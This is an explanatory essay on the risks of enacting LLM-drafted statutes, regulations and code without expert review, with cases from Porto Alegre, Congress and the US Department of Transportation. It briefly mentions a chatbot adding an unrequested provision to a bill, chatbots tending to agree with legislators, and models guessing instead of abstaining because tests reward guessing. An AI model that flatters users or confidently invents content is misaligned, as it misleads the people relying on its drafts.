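# Laws and Software Written by Large Language Models: The Risks of Adopting Them Unreviewed

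## How laws and programs are normally written and checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in response to a written request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Legislators, officials and programmers now use them to draft statutes, regulations and software, and some of those drafts have taken effect with little or no expert review. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Making software by describing it to a model and accepting the code without reading it is called vibe coding, and it has already led to accidents.

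Long before LLMs, lawmaking and software engineering each had an established sequence of reviewers who read a draft before it took effect. The danger of an LLM's draft depends a good deal on how many of those reviewers still read it.

### How a model produces text

An LLM writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the prompt and the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until its output resembles a huge body of existing text. A second stage, post-training, steers it towards answers that people rate highly. The model doesn't look up statutes as it writes unless the developer has connected it to a search tool.

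Fluent output can therefore be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the statistical reason. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has little to go on if the training text mentions it once or never. They prove that a model's error rate just after pretraining is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, minus two correction terms. The first is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is small where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The second measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and they argue that it is small after pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, such a model should be expected to answer at least a fifth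 of birthday questions falsely. In May 2025, they asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Section numbers in statutes and names of software packages are mostly arbitrary, so a model can't reliably infer them from general patterns. It can therefore write a flawless legal sentence around an invented reference, meaning a citation, statute, study or package that does not exist.

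Post-training lowers the error rate but does not eliminate errors, which Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to how developers grade their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when uncertain. Researchers disagree about whether false output can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of it on all possible inputs, but also evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. A model that declines every question makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would be useless for drafting. For someone reading a draft, polished writing is poor evidence of accuracy.

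### From policy idea to statute

Anyone can suggest an idea for a bill in the US Congress or help write it, but only a member may introduce it. Legislative counsel are the lawyers in a legislature who turn policy requests into precise legal text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, no House rule requires members to use them, but their use is "nearly universal", and a bill may go through several drafts before it is ready to be introduced. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel says it aims for language that is clear, concise and legally effective.

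Much of the checking happens before any text is written. In the Oregon Legislature, a drafter must first understand the idea, often by talking it through with the member who wants it, and then work out its legal effects, which often means researching statutes, court decisions and administrative rules. Some ideas are dropped at this stage because they would violate the state or federal constitution. An LLM produces the full text first, and the research happens afterwards or not at all.

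The lawyers who do this work are short of time. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that his office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the Congress of 2023–24. Members introduced 10,564 of those bills. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so it prepared nearly 450 bills and more than 300 amendments per attorney. Requests in the first 60 days of the next Congress were 72 percent higher than in the same period two years earlier, though Burke did not connect the rise with AI. He also described a new "formatting only" track, in which the office lays out a client's own text as a bill without any legal review. This can save a busy office time, but it also means that a text can reach the House looking exactly like a professional draft when no lawyer in the office has considered what it does.

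Once a bill has a number and a committee, its sponsor can no longer correct it, and even a cosmetic change requires an amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what follows. The committee chair picks the few bills that will get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups point out a bill's strengths and weaknesses, but a bill can advance without one. At a markup, committee members propose and vote on changes to the text. The House considers most bills that reach the floor under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Both chambers must pass identical text before the President can sign the bill.

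A bill that goes through the full legislative process faces opponents who have good reason to look for faults in it. But votes settle policy and do not guarantee that anyone has read every line. The defence authorisation bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee, members filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the version the House passed was 1,484 pages long. After enactment, the next close reading may come in court, when two parties disagree about what a provision means.

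### From proposal to regulation

Statutes often leave the details to government agencies, which fill them in through rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding regulations under a statute. A valid regulation binds people as a statute does, but legislators don't vote on it, so the procedure relies on written explanations and outside review instead. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposed rule and cites its legal authority, takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days, and then publishes the final rule with an explanation of its basis and responses to the comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

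The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews significant rules, such as those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. It reviews the draft once before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is published, and circulates the draft to other agencies. Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) reports that each review takes up to about 90 days.

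The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that an agency must base a rule on the record, which includes the comments, scientific data and expert opinions it has gathered, and may not decide by counting supporters and opponents. Courts require the agency to answer significant comments. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the people affected by the rule have had a fair chance to object to what it contains.

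Anyone harmed by a final rule can usually sue. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, US courts set aside agency actions that are not reasonable and reasonably explained. Ascher (2026), a lawyer who writes on administrative law, notes in the opinion piece *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that the test is deferential in theory but can be rigorous in practice. A court can reject a rule because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, or because its explanation contradicts its own evidence. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to address one concern, about what would happen if the rule ended up applying to only some of the states. Challengers can therefore attack the written reasoning as well as the operative text, and a false statement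 in the explanation can lead a court to set the rule aside.

Some rules get little review from outside the government before they take effect. An agency can skip the proposal and the public comments if it shows "good cause", such as an emergency, and guidance documents require neither. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency collects comments afterwards.

### From request to running software

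A change to a program also begins with a request, as when a customer reports a fault or a manager wants a new feature. A careful team turns the request into a specification, which states what the program is meant to do, so that someone can check the result against it. A programmer writes the code and runs tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The programmer then submits a pull request, which proposes the change for review and acceptance, and someone else reads the change in a step called code review.

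Google has published details of how it reviews code. Another engineer, often but not always a teammate, checks that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, then marks it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". One LGTM is enough by default, but the change also needs approvals covering ownership of that part of the code and its readability. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at the company, 12 interviews and a survey of 44 engineers. University of Waterloo course slides summarising the study give a median change of about 24 lines, a median time to approval of under four hours and a median of one approver. They also report that reviewers look mainly at whether colleagues will be able to read and maintain the code, and that finding defects is welcome but not the only purpose. This kind of review suits small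 changes by an author who understands them, but a model can produce several thousand lines at once, and the person who submits them may not understand any of them.

Engineers can also check a change during release by giving it to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this canarying and defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Engineers compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's and roll the change back if errors climb. To detect a broken release before users complain, they need monitoring, the continuous measurement of traffic and failures. Google Cloud treats monitoring as the foundation of reliable service.

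Google is a rich company with decades of practice, so its habits are a poor guide to the norm. Outside regulated fields such as aviation and medical devices, a lone developer can skip every one of these steps, and software has no general counterpart to the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Four degrees of delegation

People who say they "used AI" for a bill or a program may mean very different things. We can separate four degrees of AI use by what the human still does.

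1. Research help: the model finds or summarises material, and a person writes the text.
2. A first draft that an expert edits: the model writes, and someone who knows the field checks the substance against the sources and rewrites what is wrong.
3. A draft that someone only proofreads: a person corrects typing errors and awkward phrases but takes the substance on trust.
4. A draft adopted as it came: nobody reads it closely before the vote, the signature or the release.

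The risk of unreviewed adoption lies in the last two. Unreviewed here means adopted or released before a competent person has read the text closely enough to answer for it. Proofreading does not meet that standard. A proofreader looks for things that seem wrong, but an invented reference usually has the right format and a plausible title, and only a search for the original will show that it is false. Research help and expert editing also carry risks, since a model's summary of existing law can mislead the person who relies on it, but in both cases someone is responsible for catching the error.

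The distinction between editing and proofreading is hard to enforce because the two look alike to outsiders. Ascher quotes a fear among staff at the US Department of Transportation that their work would be reduced to having "to proofread this machine product". He argues that an agency must independently confirm the reasoning in a rule, and that this could well take as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. He concedes that no court has tested the argument. If he is right, checking will use up much of the time that an agency hopes to save on drafting.

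### Law and code compared

Statutes and programs are both precise texts that others carry out, and a small slip in wording can change what either does. Suppose a legislature wants to give free bus travel to everyone aged 65 or more, but the drafter writes "over 65", and the programmer of the ticket machines requires the passenger's age in whole years to be greater than 65. The machines will refuse free travel to every 65-year-old until someone changes that line of code. The statute's effect is less certain. An official may also exclude all 65-year-olds, while a judge may hold that a person is over 65 from the day after their 65th birthday. Human interpreters can sometimes correct for a bad draft, which a processor cannot do, but people may wait a long time to learn which reading holds.

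The larger difference is in how errors are found and corrected. A programmer can test the ticket machine's code before release with a passenger aged exactly 65, see the refusal and fix the error that morning. If the error is missed, passengers will complain on the first day and a patch can follow within hours. Nobody can run a statute, so it is tested only in disputes that somebody has the money and motive to pursue, often years after enactment. Correcting it takes another bill, with the same votes in both chambers and the same signature. An agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule must generally repeat the rulemaking procedure. For a significant rule, two full OIRA reviews, a 60-day comment period and the 30-day wait add up to about nine months, not counting the time spent writing the rule or reading the comments.

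Software faults can do harm even when they are repaired quickly. A patch does not recover personal records that a thief has already copied, and a fault in widely used code can reach millions of people before anyone notices. Software and law also rely on different safeguards. Code at a company like Google may have only one human reader, but tests, gradual release and monitoring help catch what that reader misses. A law has many potential readers before adoption, but very little besita litigation to catch faults afterwards. If those readers assume that someone else has checked the draft, the first person to examine a provision closely may be a lawyer whose client it has already harmed.

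## Bills and ordinances drafted by chatbots

### The water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He described the idea to ChatGPT in a prompt of 289 characters. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT returned a bill of eight articles and a rationale for it, but the text stopped short at a length limit. Rosário didn't notice until the council's legislative drafting section warned him, so he went back to ChatGPT for help.

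ChatGPT had also added a provision he hadn't asked for, which exempted the owner from paying the water bill until the city replaced the meter. "I thought it was a good idea, and I kept it," he said later.

The council approved the bill unanimously and the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed only afterward how he had produced it, and said he was doing so to start a debate. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, an Associated Press article by Jeantet and Savarese, reported that he had presented the text to his colleagues without making a single change or telling them where it came from. This is consistent with his second request to ChatGPT if he meant that he had made no changes himself. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, acknowledged that no law forbade what Rosário had done but called it a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws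 might follow.

Rosário evidently read the draft, since he liked one of its provisions, but he missed that it had no ending. His review was closer to proofreading than to expert editing, and he did not proofread very carefully. The drafting section caught the missing ending, but that is a fault of form, which a reader can notice without knowing the bill's subject.

Someone who runs a water utility should have reviewed the water-bill provision. If a thief took a family's meter in March and the city fitted a new one in June, the family would owe nothing for three months of water, however much it used. A utility manager would want to know whether the exemption starts on the day of the theft or the day of the report, whether it covers a whole block of flats that shares one meter, and whether an owner could extend it by reporting late. ChatGPT generated the exemption without any study of Porto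 Alegre's water supply, and the councillor who accepted it hadn't thought of it himself, though it may well be a fair way to make the city hurry. The council passed the bill unanimously, which suggests that nobody disliked it enough to look for problems.

The councillors had the whole text in front of them, but they might have read it more closely if they had known that a chatbot drafted it. Legislators who vote on a colleague's bill usually assume that the colleague has thought about each provision and could defend it, and here that assumption was partly wrong.

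Rosário argued in his defence that councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does the same in its own way, from a database of laws on the internet. He has a point about the copying, which is not a careful method either. But a council that copies an ordinance can ask the other city whether it worked, what it cost and whether anyone sued over it. ChatGPT composes new text from patterns in its training data, so there may be no city to ask. Both reports focus on how the ordinance came about, and neither the missing ending nor the extra provision is evidence that it harmed anyone.

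Two American legislators had openly tried something similar that year. Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, used ChatGPT to write a bill regulating generative AI and said that it produced about 70 percent of what his office needed. McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that the California congressman Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI, and introduced it as the first federal legislation written by AI. A resolution of that kind changes nobody's rights or duties, so a drafting error in it would have done little harm.

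### Errors that reach the House's drafting lawyers

Three years later, in the summer of 2026, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. The Next Web's summary of the interviews, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, reports that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the office's lawyers were struggling to keep up with the corrections. Four staffers involved in drafting said the practice was becoming routine in the House.

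The errors they described can involve only a few words. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI will miss the differences between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Suppose Congress wants to help households insulate their homes, and a family spends $1,000 on the work. A credit takes $1,000 off the family's tax bill. A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves $220 if its top tax rate is 22 percent. An exclusion exempts income from tax, so it would help only if someone else, such as the power company, paid the family $1,000 towards the work, saving it the $220 of tax on that payment. A grant is a payment from the government, which normally requires Congress to appropriate the money and an agency to distribute it. A family too poor to owe income tax gets the full $1,000 from a grant and nothing from a deduction. It gets something from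 a credit only if the drafter has made the credit refundable, meaning that the government pays out whatever exceeds the tax owed.

A member who tells a chatbot to "give families $1,000 for insulation" has not chosen among these options. The chatbot's draft will include one of them anyway, and the text will read smoothly whichever one it is.

Definitions go wrong in a similar way. A person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "State" as only the 50 states, which can shut Washington, D.C. and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Imagine a bill that divides $510 million equally among the states for replacing lead pipes:

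- If "State" means each of the 50 states, each receives $10.2 million and the District of Columbia gets nothing.
- If "State" means each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, there are 51 shares of $10 million. The District gains $10 million and every state loses $200,000.
- If "State" also includes every federally recognised tribe, of which there are more than 570, each share falls below $1 million, and a tribe of a few hundred people receives as much as California.

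Presumably nobody wants the third result. To include the tribes sensibly, the drafter would have to reserve part of the fund for them and write a separate formula, and somebody would have to decide the size of that part. The territories, such as Puerto Rico and Guam, raise the same problem. Federal law contains both narrow and broad definitions of "State", so a proofreader would not notice the mistake in the first version without knowing whom the programme is supposed to reach.

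Chatbots are also weak at statutory citations, which matter more in a bill than in an essay because most American bills amend existing law. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* quotes the tax scholar George Yin, who says such a bill may be "just a series of snippets" that only a specialist could read in context. A typical snippet strikes certain words from a paragraph of existing law and inserts others. If the citation is wrong, the new words go into the wrong provision or can't be inserted at all.

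A citation to a real provision can still be wrong. The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject, but Congress has enacted only some of its titles as law in their own right. A bill changing Medicare's rule on what the programme will not pay for should amend section 1862 of the Social Security Act, which is the law itself, rather than section 1395y of title 42, where the rule appears in the Code. Many documents give both numbers together, so a model could easily pick the wrong one. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that incorrect references were "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Neither he nor anyone else quoted gave an error rate, so we don't know how common the lawyers' reported mistakes are.

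### Why repair can take longer than drafting

Politico reports, citing one anonymous person who has advised the office on AI, that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. The report gives no timing data, and Burke, who heads the office, declined to comment. According to The Next Web, he wrote in March 2026 testimony that text from outside the office, whether produced by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. His testimony supports the general idea but is much weaker than the anonymous claim. It also covers bad drafts from lobbyists and interest groups, which were a problem long before chatbots.

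Chatbot drafts are probably slow to repair. According to TaxProf Blog, when Ward Hussey was the House's principal tax drafter, members of Congress first agreed on a policy in a "conceptual markup", a committee session with no bill text. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives, such as whether the money should be a credit or a grant, before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the statute. A lawyer who receives a finished chatbot draft has to work backwards from the text to what the member wanted, and find out whether the member or the model chose each doubtful phrase. The staffer who sent the draft often won't know. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* notes that, according to Politico's sources, staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply".

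This weakening of expert drafting began long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require actual legislative language before a markup, and over time outside groups supplied more of the text. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI may be the endpoint of this process but could also help reverse some of it. A staffer could use a model for the part of Hussey's work that came before the drafting, having it generate questions about ramifications and alternatives until the policy is settled. That seems right, and it would require little more than patience. But a chatbot will also produce a whole bill straight away if asked.

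### What the workload figures can tell us

The office has grown, but its lawyers are less experienced. It had 47 attorneys in 2018 and, according to The Next Web, 78 in 2025. About 58 percent of them have less than ten years of service, up from 40 percent in 2018. Burke told Congress in 2025 that hiring creates a "training bottleneck", because the experts who draft in each area of law must also train the newcomers. Someone who has worked on tax bills for thirty years will probably spot a misplaced credit faster than someone in their second year, so the drafts that need the most experienced readers are arriving when a smaller share of the office's lawyers have long experience.

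Press coverage of the AI problem often cites a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Burke's 2026 testimony gives totals for the first 13 months, over which requests rose only 5.7 percent. Subtracting the first 60 days from the 13-month totals explains most of the difference between the two figures.

| Requests received | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
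|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

The surge came entirely at the start. For the next eleven months or so, the office received slightly fewer requests than in the same months two years earlier. Some members may simply have sent in their ideas sooner. The political circumstances also differed. In January 2023 the House needed 15 ballots to elect a Speaker, while in January 2025 one party controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency and was in a hurry to legislate. Either could have widened the gap even if no one had used a chatbot. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'* left out the 60-day window and reported that requests for all of 2025 were up 72 percent on two years earlier, which badly overstates the change.

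Neither percentage measures the effect of AI, because the office counts requests without recording how they were written. A 40-page chatbot draft counts as one request, just as a one-page memo does, even though it takes the office more hours to handle. The longer trend is not clear evidence of an effect either. Members introduced 49 percent more bills in the Congress of 2021–22 than in that of 2015–16 (9,709, up from 6,536), but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period. In March 2026 Burke wrote that "in the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". He is well placed to make that forecast, but he was also explaining his office's needs to Congress.

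Measuring AI's effect on the office would require a record of which drafts a model wrote and how long the lawyers spent on each. Identifying those drafts is hard because people don't like to admit using AI. One staffer told Politico that using it for drafting still feels taboo.

The office has adopted the technology more slowly than its clients have. A group of its staff is evaluating Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as legal research, and the office already uses the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the suite, complained to Politico that members and interest groups can write with commercial AI but the lawyers who must check the results cannot use it.

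Politico also reported that no bill either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is somewhat reassuring, since legislative counsel are evidently still catching a good deal and most introduced bills never reach a vote. But the finding doesn't rule out bills that are partly AI-written. A single AI-written definition could leave out the District of Columbia, and it might go unnoticed.

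A chatbot's text can reach the House without a lawyer reading it through the formatting-only track at Burke's office, which skips legal review. Burke's description of the track makes no exception for text from a chatbot. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue about a similar gap in her state. A lobbyist could draft an amendment with a chatbot and get it directly to a committee chair, and the text could then pass without a lawyer reviewing it. She knew of no case of this happening.

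### A pasted summary and a purpose-built bot

One error reached the public record in June 2026, when the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary. The summary's first line was garbled text that included a time of day and the words "Claude responded:". *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains that a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer with its time stamp. Luna wrote in response, "Most staff use it."

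It is less clear what else Claude did. Gizmodo reports that Luna first seemed to confirm in a post that her office had used Claude at least to edit the bill, then deleted the post and replaced it with one saying that Claude was used only for the summary. She has said that AI did not write the amendment itself and that she has told her staff to double-check.

A summary has no legal force, and nobody has identified an error in the amendment's own text. But members had filed hundreds of amendments to the same bill, and a busy colleague may read only the summary. A fluent but wrong summary could have misled people about what they were voting on, and nobody would have shared a screenshot of it. The time stamp was an unusually visible mistake, so nobody can have read even the first line with much care before filing the amendment.

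Luna had not broken any House rule. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the House's internal guidance lets staff use a chatbot to draft legislation but not to finalise it. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber formally disciplining someone for breaking them. One Republican aide said he uses Copilot to write appropriations amendments, which allocate public money. Those amendments are binding if they pass, and they deserve more attention than Luna's summary got.

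Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes how the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built the "Byrd Bot" to help prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition, but a budget bill can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule limits what such a bill may contain and requires, among other things, that each provision affect the budget. In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises on the chamber's rules, found that several Republican priorities didn't qualify, and they were left out of that year's tax-and-spending law. The bot sifts through documents and generates text intended to pass the same test. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, said it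 could help his colleagues anticipate challenges and prepare better language.

Unreviewed adoption poses little risk of violating the Byrd Rule here, because the other party has every reason to challenge a doubtful provision and the parliamentarian will look at it closely. But the parliamentarian judges whether a provision belongs in a budget bill, not whether it is well drafted or does what its sponsors intend. A provision can satisfy the Byrd Rule and still define "State" badly. A tool that shapes text to get past one reviewer may also give its users too much confidence in the rest of the text. The plan was only a proposal when the committee presented it in January 2026, and many congressional Republicans doubted that they could pass another reconciliation bill that year.

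### Why legislators turn to chatbots

The share of state legislative staff who use AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures survey data cited in the newsletter State of the Art. Pluribus News (2025) reported the same figures and added that most states had no official policy on how staff may use generative AI. The survey counted staff who used AI for any legislative work, from summarising a hearing to drafting a criminal statute, so 44 percent is not an estimate of how many bills a model has written.

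Legislators who explain why they use AI mostly cite limited time and staff. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Priestley says that legislators in Vermont and many other states have neither offices nor paid staff, and that AI lets her be "in more places at one time", for instance by using automatic transcripts to follow hearings in several committees.

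Congress is far better off but has its own shortages. Noveck (2025), in written testimony for a House hearing, noted that committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980 and that the expert staff of Congress's three main support agencies has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. She added that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, which required judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, has shifted work to congressional offices. If she is right, Congress must write more precise statutes with fewer people. People familiar with House operations also told the Post that Congress could not oversee agencies effectively if it fell behind them in using AI.

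A chatbot's draft should be compared with the work of whoever would otherwise write it, who may not be an expert. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". He added that senior staff and eventually the members vet those first drafts. This is the strongest case for the practice, but it depends on the vetting, and the legislators with the most reason to use a chatbot have the fewest people to check its drafts. A Vermont legislator without staff, for example, has no senior aide to review the draft, though she may have legislative counsel if she chooses to use them.

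Priestley's method shows how someone with few resources can do this well. While using a model to see how other states protect the data they hold, she found a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and based her bill on the California statute. She says she always runs a proposal past another person, but she doesn't know how many of her colleagues are "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things".

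She also worries about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, since legislators often consult them to build a case for a bill. An intern might also agree to please the boss, but a hostile witness at a committee hearing would not. Calo worries that models trained on existing laws will steer legislators towards what other legislatures have already done, which is a drawback when they want to change the old approach.

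### The Congressional Research Service's test

Most of the evidence so far is anecdotal. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which supplies Congress with nonpartisan analysis, has run something closer to a proper test. It writes a public summary of each bill and has a large backlog. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the interim director, Robert Newlen, said CRS was developing five models for the task and hoped to start using them soon.

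In June 2026 Newlen's successor, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had tried six models over two years to summarize about 1,000 bills. She said less than 3 percent of the summaries met CRS standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The congressional news service Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which means fewer than 90 met the standards.

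The result is bad, but the 97 percent of summaries that failed were not necessarily false. CRS judged them on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, and the published figure does not separate these. A summary that described every provision correctly but dwelt on a minor one might have failed for relevance. We would also want to know how often a new analyst's first draft meets the same standards, since CRS presumably edits those too. The figure pools six models over two years in which the technology improved quickly, so the best of them may have done noticeably better than the average. CRS also had some reason to stress the weakness of what it had, because it was asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialist staff. Still, it would be odd for an agency to exaggerate a failure this much to the committee that oversees it.

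A failure rate for summarizing bills also can't be converted into a failure rate for drafting them, because the tasks need different skills. Summarizing sounds easier, since the model only has to restate the bill in front of it and doesn't have to write law that fits into the existing Code. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested a more direct test to McQue, in which trained people and models would look for errors in the same draft legislation and researchers would compare the results. A legislature would then know which errors it could rely on a model to find and which still need a lawyer.

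CRS has meanwhile changed its approach. Donfried explained in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* that her staff had divided the work of summarising a bill into steps and were looking for those that AI could do. One such step is identifying which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise them first. An error in this step wastes some of an analyst's time but does not give the public false information. CRS also plans to evaluate five commercial tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 fiscal year.

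In *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, praised Representative Keith Self's office for building its own AI tool to summarise introduced bills. Self's tool may be better than the six models that CRS tried, and a summary for his own staff does not have to meet the standard of one that CRS publishes. But at the same hearing, Donfried told members that she was not confident that AI models would produce accurate analysis for them, and advised them to go to CRS first.

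## Regulations and official policies drafted by AI inside governments

A bill drafted by a chatbot still needs votes from legislators who may dislike it, but a regulation can bind the public without such a vote. The people who know a regulation's subject best are usually the agency's own experts. If a model takes over most of their drafting, the first people to think the text through may be White House reviewers, the public and the courts. Several governments have proposed something close to this, though most of what they have announced is still only planned.

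### The US Department of Transportation's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) watched a demonstration of how Gemini, Google's LLM, could write regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into the department's version of Gemini, which produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, disclosed the plan to draft regulations with Gemini in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staffers.

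The missing regulatory text is the part that binds people and the only part an inspector can enforce. Suppose DOT wants railways to inspect the brakes of tank cars more often. The preamble of the notice would discuss past accidents, the cost to railways and the alternatives. The regulatory text would state which cars the rule covers, how often someone must inspect them, who is qualified to do it and what records the railway must keep. A few keywords don't specify any of these details, so Gemini would have had to invent them. One improvised demonstration is weak evidence of what the model could do with a full brief, but it doesn't support the presenter's claims for it either.

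One attendee recalled him saying that Gemini could handle 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. This may be true by word count, since preambles are long and much of their language is standard, but the rest could contain nearly all of the hard decisions. According to another recollection, he called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". A judge would disagree, because courts look in the preamble for the agency's reasons.

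At a meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set a target of 30 days for taking a rule from idea to a draft ready for OIRA, the White House's regulatory office. He said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he said the department did not even need a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone."

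A 20-minute draft would leave almost the whole month for experts to check it, which could be plenty for a simple rule. But the department has fewer experts than before, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net of hiring, since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. If it also produces many more rules, each will get a smaller share of the experts' time. The 30 days would end when OIRA's review begins, and the later steps can still take about nine months for a significant rule. The plan therefore saves time mainly at the stage where the department's own specialists would otherwise work out what the rule should do.

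Mike Horton, DOT's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking" and warned that people would get hurt. He said the plan did not exist when he left, so he was not speaking from inside knowledge of its details. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism.

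The plan probably did not reach as far as Zerzan suggested. He called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them doubted his claim, and one attributed it to marketing. The strongest evidence of actual use came from a staffer who had attended a briefing on the matter and said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

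Officials have since described more modest uses of AI. In July, the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, credited AI with speeding up rulemaking by helping the department digest the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complex rules, according to *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026). *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that DOT uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral. It is still unclear what became of the aviation rule.

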